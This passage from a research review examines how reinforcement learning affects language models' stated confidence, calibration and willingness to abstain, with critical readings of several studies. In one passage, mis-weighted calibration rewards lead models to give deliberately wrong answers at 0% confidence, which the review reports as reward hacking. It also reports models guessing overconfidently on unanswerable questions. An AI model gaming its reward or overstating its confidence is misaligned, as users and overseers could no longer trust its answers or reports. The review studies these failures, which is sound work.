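Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured that side effect. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. To vary how much information the model had, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They compared ordinary RLVR with their own method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), which also rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

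| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on the other sets | ECE on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| After RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. The abstract's claim that it hurts calibration was true only on the other six datasets.

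A model that always gives 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. The RLVR model's error rates were 37.0% and 46.1%, almost exactly the same as its ECEs, so it must have given close to 100% nearly every time. It did this even though two thirds of the HotpotQA questions lacked a paragraph needed to answer them. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

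ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the average stated confidence on either group of questions was at most about 93% before training. On the six other sets, RLVR therefore raised confidence by at least six points, while accuracy hardly moved and the model's reliability did not drop.

Ma and colleagues found a similar rise when they trained Qwen3 8B on maths problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each response against other responses to the same problem. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

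They conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse, but their figures support this much less clearly than they support a rise in confidence. Over five maths tests, the ECE of token-level confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. They therefore rely on a score that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and this score rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their own definition, the score is part of the ECE and cannot exceed it, yet it does, so they must have calculated the two differently. For stated confidence, the same score fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

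### Adding a reward for calibration

RLCR asks the model for an answer and a stated confidence q, and gives it this reward:

R = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score. A wrong answer gets a reward of −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

The best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the average reward is

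p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, or 2(p − q). The average reward therefore rises while q is below p and falls once q is above it. It is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

On the question with two readings, the best policy under RLCR is to answer the first reading every time and state 51%. The stated confidence would be exactly right, but the samples would still all agree, so RLCR corrects only one of the two signals. It also gives the model no reason to abstain, because replying "I don't know" with a confidence of zero earns 0, while answering earns p². A request for clarification also earns 0, unless the training lets the user reply.

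In the experiments, RLCR was only slightly less accurate than RLVR and much better calibrated. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 0.9 points lower, and the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On maths problems, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with RLVR, and the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The reward improved calibration much more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.34.

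RLCR was less successful on unfamiliar questions, where its ECE of 0.21 was still high. The model also sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. The ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is an average over complete and incomplete questions, so it could mask overconfidence on one kind and underconfidence on the other.

Giving the squared term too much weight can reward the model for answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues trained small models with several reward functions, including versions of RLCR that multiply the squared term by a constant k. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states the confidence that maximizes its reward, the average reward is p − kp(1 − p). When k is 2, this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative for p between 0 and one half. The model then does better by giving an answer that is certain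 to be wrong and stating 0%, which earns a reward of 0.

This happened when Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with the plain correctness reward, 20.3% with k = 1 and 9.6% with k = 2. Models trained with such faulty rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

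Tan and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking. But when a question doesn't provide enough evidence to answer it, "Unknown" is arguably a better reply than a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right. Doubling the squared term in effect gave the model an incentive to abstain when its confidence was below 50%, but it was as unstable as the fixed penalty in *KARL*. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, whereas the model trained only for correctness solved about half of the easy ones.

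Among the rewards that did not encourage deliberate mistakes, the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models. Adding RLCR's squared term with k = 1 corrected most of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by at most about two points at any difficulty level.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward is a mistake. If each possible response has a fixed level of confidence, and correct responses have higher confidence on average than wrong ones, then training for accuracy raises average confidence by making correct responses more likely. But if the model is already overconfident, training for calibration has to lower average confidence, so the two kinds of training conflict.

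Training changes accuracy as well as confidence, but this proof treats accuracy as fixed. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a wrong response to a right one raises accuracy by one point. It raises average confidence by at most one point, because confidence ranges from 0 to 1. So in the proof's setting, training for accuracy never widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. The fall in ECE on HotpotQA after RLVR is consistent with this.

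The case for separating the two goals therefore depends on experiments. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness trains only the reasoning and answer. The confidence gets a higher reward the closer it is to a weighted average of whether this response was right and the share of eight responses to the same problem that were right. The table gives averages over five maths tests when each model also had to state its confidence.

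| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR and only slightly better calibrated. RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO, the same small drop that Damani and colleagues found, but the gap was larger on some tests. On one set of programming problems, RLCR solved 26.7%, GRPO 32.0% and DCPO 31.4%. Separating the goals did help. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.258.

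DCPO has a weakness on ambiguous questions, which these maths and programming tests could not reveal. Its confidence reward uses the plain gap between confidence and target, where RLCR uses the squared gap. Take a model that always answers the first of the two readings. Its eight responses to a given user are then all right or all wrong, so the target is 1 for 51% of users and 0 for the rest. If the model states a confidence of c, the average gap is

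0.51(1 − c) + 0.49c = 0.51 − 0.02c

This is smallest when c is 1, so DCPO would train the model to state 100% confidence on a question where RLCR would train it to state 51%. Tan and colleagues point out that rewards like DCPO's do not necessarily encourage calibrated confidence.

### Rewarding several answers

RLCR and DCPO train a model to give one answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead trained Qwen3 8B to give three different answers in one reply, and rewarded it for each correct one. A second version also asked for a confidence in each answer and subtracted the average squared gap between confidence and correctness from the reward, as in RLCR.

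This reward removes the incentive to drop a reading. A model that answers both readings of the 51/49 question earns a full point whichever one the user meant, while a model that answers only the more likely reading earns 0.51 on average.

Puri and colleagues tested the method on DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions that each come with a list of plausible diagnoses. Three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLVR contained an average of 0.62 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.79 in a set of three from the model trained to give several answers. Without further training, the RLVR model averaged 0.67 when told to list three diagnoses. When each model produced 30 diagnoses, the one trained for several answers gave about eight different ones and the RLVR model about four. Ordinary RLVR thus left the model with little variety even on questions with several valid answers, although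 the reward did not penalize any of them.

The improvement came with a drop in the accuracy of the first diagnosis on the list, from 50% to 42%, so a user who reads only the first answer would be worse off. On short programming tasks, however, first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

Calibration depended on the kind of uncertainty. On DDXPlus, the ECE of the first answer was 0.01 when the model gave three answers with confidences, and 0.02 when RLCR trained it to give one. On HotpotQA questions with one or both of the needed paragraphs missing, the ECE was 0.31 with three answers and 0.13 with one. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, but fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer. A list of three answers can therefore falsely suggest that it covers all the possibilities.

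### Abstention after reasoning training

The experiments so far mostly measured confidence in answers that the models gave. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether models answer when they should not. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
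- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal views.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. The benchmark also counts an answer with a clear caveat as abstaining. Its group of questions on personal views includes the MoralChoice dilemmas, so a firm choice between two defensible actions counts as a failure. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

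The 20 models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained less often on unanswerable questions, by 24% on average. They did worse even on maths and science questions, the focus of their training.

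The 24% figure does not directly measure the effect of the reward, because both reasoning models, a Llama version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, learned by imitating written examples of reasoning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, when the model imitated good replies and then learned from data showing which replies were preferred, but it fell during the RLVR stage.

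Questions with missing background details were an exception. On these, abstention fell sharply in the first stage, when the model was still learning to imitate example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this happened because the examples included too few incomplete questions. RLVR therefore cannot fully explain the drop in abstention on unclear prompts like the one in the dog example.

When s1.1 could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its reasoning often contained expressions of doubt before a definite final answer.

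Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the user's question, made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often. The prompt described when a model should not answer directly, and it did not cause many unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider this a practical aid that does not fix a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. But a model that abstains at the right times when told to must be able to recognise at least some unanswerable questions, so part of the problem must be a tendency to answer them anyway.

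### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found more evidence of that tendency. They gave five open reasoning models unsolvable maths problems, such as ones missing a necessary fact. In the prompt, they told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of 284 such problems.

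Some of the failures were unfinished attempts rather than confident answers. The weakest model, a Llama 8B version of DeepSeek R1, invented missing facts and answered 28% of the problems. On another 55%, it reached its 10,000-token limit without a conclusion, often after returning repeatedly to the same difficulty. A low abstention rate can therefore make a model seem confidently wrong more often than it is.

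The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find out whether the models had detected the missing information. By the end of the reasoning, most probes correctly classified problems as solvable or unsolvable more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also interrupted the models during reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that would have run out of tokens, the model replied "I don't know" at one of these interruptions.

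The title's claim that the models err knowingly goes further than this evidence. A probe can find information that the model does not use. The activations also came from text in which a model may already have written that something was missing, so the probe may partly have detected those written statements.

Liu and colleagues could still use the information. When a probe detected an unsolvable problem, they inserted a strict instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything was missing. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points.

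Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models usually identified missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning. To discourage this, they trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters using a reward that penalised the share of the reasoning that came after the first sentence to mention the missing information. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and 40% were answerable.

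Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 points on average (14.7% in the abstract), and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points. A simpler penalty on total length shortened the reasoning even more but lowered accuracy by nine points.

Despite the paper's title, rewarding accuracy alone, without rewarding shorter reasoning, also raised abstention significantly. It lowered performance on answerable questions by only two points. Unlike the usual RLVR reward, all the rewards in this study counted abstaining on an unanswerable question as correct. Rewarding efficiency mainly helped the models reach their answers sooner.

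This result suggests that developers can teach abstention with the same kind of reinforcement learning that often suppresses it, if they include unanswerable questions in the training and give credit for recognising them. It is uncertain how well this training carries over to other questions and prompts, because the test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, and the prompt warned the models that information might be missing.

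### Large differences between current models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they do not know a fact. The hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience test is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's November 2026 article "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", and the others from its October 2026 article "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

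| Model | Share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model's total number of wrong answers depends on how much it knows as well as on these figures. A model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 6% of all questions, while one that gets 40% right and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong on about 7%.

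The range from 4% to 59% shows that a leading model need not guess often. But the test covers missing knowledge, and its results may not carry over to ambiguous prompts. On the matched questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence was an excellent signal of gaps in its knowledge but a poor signal that a question lacked a detail. A model that rarely guesses at obscure facts could still answer "Who played Spider-Man?" with a single name, even though several actors have played him.

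## Experiments that raise or lower a model's confidence

A model that often guesses may be too confident in its answers, or it may be willing to answer at low confidence. Comparing a model before and after training can't separate these explanations, because training may change both. A more direct approach is to change a model's confidence, or the confidence it needs before it answers, and measure how its behaviour changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried both in a four-phase experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

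Their account of abstention has two stages. The model first forms an answer with some confidence C, then compares C with a threshold T. The higher C is above T, the less likely the model is to abstain:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ))

When C equals T, the model abstains half the time. The parameter τ sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises past the threshold.

### Forced answers, then free abstention

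In the first phase, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions. The researchers made each question multiple-choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the models had to choose one of the four.

The researchers recorded two kinds of confidence. The first was the token-level confidence in the chosen option, which they corrected by temperature scaling on another 1,000 questions. For the second, stated confidence, they showed each model its own answer in a separate prompt and had it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models could not yet abstain, so neither measure could reflect a decision to do so.

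In the second phase, the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining to the same questions. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. They then fitted the formula, adjusted for each question's difficulty, to find the threshold that best explained each model's choices.

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed | Implicit threshold |
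|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38.6% |

Gemma's threshold was 38.6% (38.4% elsewhere in the paper), so it usually answered even when it was more likely to be wrong than right. Its τ was 0.18, so on a question of average difficulty it would abstain about 62% of the time at a confidence of 0.3 and 9% at 0.8. GPT-4o's threshold is less certain, because it is about 56% in the paper's fit for confidence alone.

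For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic or how much Wikipedia had on it. But confidence alone left most of the variation unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a measure of fit where 0 is no better than always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so they tested the account only on models that abstain fairly often.

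Abstaining also reduced GPT-4o's correct answers more than its wrong ones. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell by 33.7 points, from 63.7% to 30.0%, while the share it answered wrongly fell by 22.9 points.

### Steering confidence inside Gemma

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, for example if a question's obscurity affected both. The third phase therefore used *activation steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. The researchers steered only Gemma because the method requires access to those activations.

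The direction for confidence comes from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstention option available. On 25 of them, the probability of its answer was far above the probability of abstaining, and on the other 25 the gap was small. The direction is the average activation on the first group minus the average on the second, so adding it should raise confidence and subtracting it should lower confidence.

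On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The two steered figures are averages over steering at layers 30 to 40.

When Gemma was steered from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence extreme, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. This implies that only about half of the additional answers it gave at high confidence were right. That is better than the 25% expected from random guessing, but the higher confidence did not come from new knowledge.

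The researchers then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through each of several intermediate changes. They considered two:

- **Confidence:** steering moved probability from the abstention option to the real answers. This accounted for 67.1% of the effect.
- **The decision rule:** steering changed how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. This accounted for 26.2%.

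Each share comes from multiplying two estimates. For confidence, the first is how much steering changed the probabilities, and the second is how strongly such changes reduced abstention. Their product is about −0.55, out of a total effect of −0.82.

### Telling the models what threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. The corresponding thresholds were 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, so at this confidence all four abstained more often than the instruction required.

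Gemma's result also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The experiment therefore shows only that Gemma can respond to a stated threshold, not that it usually will.

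A number in a prompt can change a model's decisions even if the prompt does not mention confidence. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether AI had written a text, and the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. In 48 of 72 comparisons, the higher figure made the models more likely to answer "AI", but they distinguished the two kinds of text about equally well at both figures. In the other 24 comparisons, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either share.

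First-phase confidence continued to predict abstention at the different thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the instructions changed the threshold and left confidence essentially unchanged. But they recorded this confidence before giving the instructions, so the instructions could not have affected it. Confidence measured during the fourth phase predicted abstention more closely, with a correlation of −0.91 compared with −0.69, and the stated threshold had little further influence. They conclude that this later measure already reflected the instruction.

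The same problem weakens the mediation analysis, which also used confidence measured while Gemma could abstain. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option had the highest probability. The analysis measured confidence by the change in the gap between the best real answer and the abstention option. Because this gap also determined whether Gemma abstained, the measure was bound to explain much of the effect. Steering that only made Gemma less willing to abstain would also have widened the gap, and so would have been counted as raising confidence.

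Some evidence suggests that the direction did represent confidence. The two groups of 25 questions differed mostly in the probability of the answer, which averaged 0.64 in one and 0.29 in the other. The probability of abstaining differed less, at 0.12 and 0.27. The experiment is good evidence that changing confidence-related activations changes abstention, but the shares of 67.1% and 26.2% don't reliably separate confidence from the threshold.

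### Why stated confidence predicts abstention

In all four models, token-level confidence was better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two predicted abstention about equally well. The table shows both comparisons. Its last three columns use the same measure of fit as before, controlling for question difficulty, topic and available information.

| Model | AUROC, token-level | AUROC, stated | Fit to abstention, token-level | Fit to abstention, stated | Fit to abstention, both |
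|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying which of its answers were right, but it predicted abstention almost as well as token-level confidence did. Combining the two improved the prediction for every model, so stated confidence must contain information about abstention that token-level confidence lacks.

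Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer. He tested eight models, including four reasoning models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, then decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Token-level confidence predicted both about equally well.

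The model's activations showed a similar difference. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that read the activations just after the answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later withdraw that answer, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The prompt had not yet mentioned that the model could withdraw its answer.

A model's stated confidence could also predict its decisions better than it predicts accuracy if the model misjudges its own knowledge. For example, a model that overestimates its knowledge of chemistry will state high confidence in its chemistry answers and stick with them, whether or not they are right. Its stated confidence is still its best estimate of being right.

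Kumaran tried to rule out such explanations by removing the part of stated confidence that it shared with token-level confidence. In the four models without reasoning, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). He argues that a noisy estimate of correctness would have left only noise, which should predict neither. But if a model decides by comparing that noisy estimate with a threshold, the noise will also affect the decision. The results therefore don't settle whether stated confidence reflects readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. Under either explanation, stated confidence predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

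He also steered Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with the direction for token-level confidence. The model abstained more when steered towards low confidence. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. He took the stated-confidence direction from activations recorded before the model could abstain, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering test.

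### The same behaviour from two different changes

In the two-stage account, a model may abstain less either because its confidence has risen or because its threshold for answering has fallen.

| | Confidence in the five answers | Threshold | Questions on which it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Confidence rises by 0.2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.65 | 1 |
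| Threshold falls by 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.45 | 1 |

Both changes make the model answer the same two extra questions. Asking more questions would not distinguish the changes, because the formula for abstention depends only on the difference T − C. The lower abstention after reasoning training, for example, could come from either change.

The difference still matters to users. If the original confidences were accurate, the model whose confidence rose now overstates its chance of being right by 20 points on every answer. The model with the lower threshold answers more often, but its reported confidence can still be accurate, in which case users can ignore its low-confidence answers.

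To find out whether confidence or the threshold for answering has changed, researchers need to measure confidence when the model cannot abstain, as in the first phase of the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Even then, if stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, it may rise when only the threshold has fallen. Token-level confidence seems less likely to have this problem, although it is sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

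Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found that models with similar overall scores can behave in opposite ways. On a test of when to call a tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 mini had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, with equal weight given to cases where the models should call the tool and cases where they should not. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

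They describe such behaviour with two measures from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* is how well a model distinguishes cases that call for action from cases that don't, and the *criterion* is how much evidence it needs before it acts. If H is the share of the first kind on which it acts, F is the share of the second kind, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

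sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

For example, a model that acts on 84% of the cases that call for action and 50% of the cases that don't has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of −0.5. A model that acts on 50% and 16% of these cases, respectively, has the same sensitivity but a criterion of +0.5. The two models distinguish the cases equally well, but the first is too ready to act and the second too reluctant.

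A criterion can also differ between versions of a model. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral Small 24B on yes-or-no questions about whether to use a tool in a physical situation, and found that the earlier release was too reluctant to act, while the later one was too ready to. They also changed the criterion deliberately, by training four models to imitate copies of themselves that were being steered towards action. All four became readier to act on six other benchmarks, but their ability to distinguish the cases barely changed. In one of those benchmarks, models judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, which is similar to judging whether a prompt is unclear. On yes-or-no tests, however, much of the shift may have been a general preference for answering "yes".

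These two measures can show that a model has become more likely to act without getting better at judging when it should. However, they can't distinguish a uniform rise in confidence from a drop in the threshold for acting, because both move the criterion in the same direction.

### A sentence of confidence or doubt

Adding text to a model's reasoning can also make it more or less likely to answer a question without help. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested this in *Nudgeability* with reasoning models that could either answer a question themselves or call a tool, such as a web search. They let each model finish its reasoning, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model continued from there and either answered or called the tool. Everything before the added sentence was the same in both versions, so any difference in tool use came from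 that sentence.

One question was whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza*. The model had already concluded that the answer was probably no, because Gandhi died in 1948 and the show began in 1959. After the sentence of doubt, it called the search tool to check the dates.

The main tests ran nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families on two sets of questions, for a total of 18 experiments. In all 18, models used tools more often after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points (range 1.3 to 66.5). For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

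Most of this difference came from the sentence of doubt. It raised tool use by a median of about 13 points compared with continuing the reasoning without an added sentence, while the sentence of confidence lowered it by only about 3. On one set of questions, most models rarely used the tool anyway, so added confidence could not lower its use much. But doubt also had the larger effect on the other set, where most models used the tool on at least 65% of questions.

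Saxena and Upadhyay also checked whether the changes happened on the right questions. They counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong unaided, or switched to answering on one it had got right. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%. Most changes were towards using the tool, and the models could already answer most questions, so random changes would be well targeted less than 50% of the time. For example, if a model can answer 70% of the questions, only 30% of random switches to the tool will be well targeted. The median improvement over the same number of changes on randomly chosen questions was just two points.

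Some models did better. Qwen3 4B beat random selection by almost 19 points on one set of questions, while Gemma 4 E2B was about 8 points worse than random on the same set. A model that follows the added sentence every time cannot beat random selection, because it changes its behaviour wherever it can. The weak targeting is also less surprising because the researchers added the same sentence whether or not the model was right. To target well, a model would have to ignore the sentence whenever it was wrong about the answer.

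The models had some information about which questions they could answer unaided. Without an added sentence, they used the tool more often on questions they could not answer unaided than on those they could in 17 of the 18 experiments, and the median difference over all 18 was 5.6 points. The added sentences changed how often the models used the tool, but these changes depended little on whether the models could answer a question unaided.

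Control tests ruled out some simpler explanations. Stopping and restarting the reasoning without adding a sentence had almost no effect. Adding a neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at", also usually made little difference, but it lowered Qwen3 32B's tool use by 31 points on one set of questions, more than the confident sentence did. That model may have treated the neutral sentence as a sign that it had finished. The study measured only whether models called a tool, not whether the calls would have improved their answers.

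The study also did not measure the models' confidence after adding the sentences. A sentence of doubt could increase tool use by lowering a model's confidence, by raising the confidence it requires to answer without a tool, or by acting as a cue to use a tool without changing either.

### What carries over to unclear prompts

The steering experiments are better evidence that confidence affects behaviour, because they changed internal activations related to confidence. For showing that a model's readiness to answer can change without its knowledge changing, the experiments with added sentences are better evidence. Neither the steering direction nor the added sentences contained information about whether a particular answer was right, so a model that starts answering more questions may have learned nothing new, even if its stated confidence has also risen.

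Both studies used questions whose answers the researchers could check, and in the first study the right answer was always among the options. Applying the two-stage account to ambiguous prompts is therefore an inference. It seems reasonable when a model spreads its probability over several readings, because the threshold then determines whether the model gives a low-confidence answer.

A stricter threshold would help much less when a model settles on one reading, as in the Spider-Man example. A model with 0.93 confidence in "Tom Holland" will usually name him even if the prompt tells it to abstain below 80%. Whether a model asks for clarification may also depend on whether it has detected the ambiguity, separately from its confidence in an answer. Steering along a direction for ambiguity itself would test this more directly.

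## Attempts to make confidence respond to ambiguity

If a model settles on one reading of a question, its answers won't reveal the others, even with more samples or a stricter threshold for answering. Researchers have therefore tried changing the question, looking for ambiguity in the model's internal activations, and training the model to take ambiguity into account.

### Answering each reading separately

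Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had a language model write several clarified versions of each question. For "Who played Spider-Man?", one version might name the 2002 film and another the 2017 film. The model under test then answers every version several times, and the method averages the resulting distributions of answers. The entropy of that average is the sum of two parts:

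H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C)

Here Y is the answer and C is the clarification. The last term is the average entropy that remains within each clarified version. I(Y; C), the *mutual information*, is the part due to differences between the clarifications, and it measures how much the answer depends on which reading the model received. Scherrer and colleagues used a calculation of the same form in their moral survey to test whether a model's choice changed with the wording. Unlike those rewordings, different clarifications of an ambiguous question should change the answer.

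Suppose a model always takes the Spider-Man question to be about the most recent films, so it names Tom Holland in every sample. Its answers to the unclarified question have zero entropy. It names Tobey Maguire when the question specifies the 2002 film and Holland when it specifies the 2017 film, with complete certainty each time. If the two versions are equally likely, averaging their answer distributions gives each actor a probability of one half, and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The answers to each clarified version have zero entropy, so all 0.69 comes from ambiguity that the answers to the unclarified question did not reflect.

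The table compares this case with two others.

| Case | Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Total entropy | Due to differences | Left within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, both answers known | Maguire 100% | Holland 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ambiguous question, one answer known | Maguire 100% | Holland 50%, Garfield 50% | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Clear question, answer unknown | Actor A 50%, actor B 50% | Actor A 50%, actor B 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

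The first and last cases have the same total entropy but call for different responses. The model should ask which film the user means in the first case, but asking wouldn't help in the last, because the model lacks the information to answer.

The result depends on how often the clarifications name each film. If they name the 2017 film nine times out of ten, the part due to ambiguity falls from 0.69 to 0.33. If they never name the 2002 film, that part is zero. The method can therefore fail for the same reason as the plain answers if the model that writes the clarifications omits a reading.

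The method also does not detect answer ambiguity, where a clear question has several correct answers. "Name an actor who has played Spider-Man" needs no clarification, so any variety in the model's answers counts as entropy that remains after clarification. Hou and colleagues suggest treating this remaining entropy as a lack of knowledge, on the assumption that unclear input is the only source of irreducible uncertainty. A model that knows several valid answers would then be judged to lack knowledge, as it is under the usual signals.

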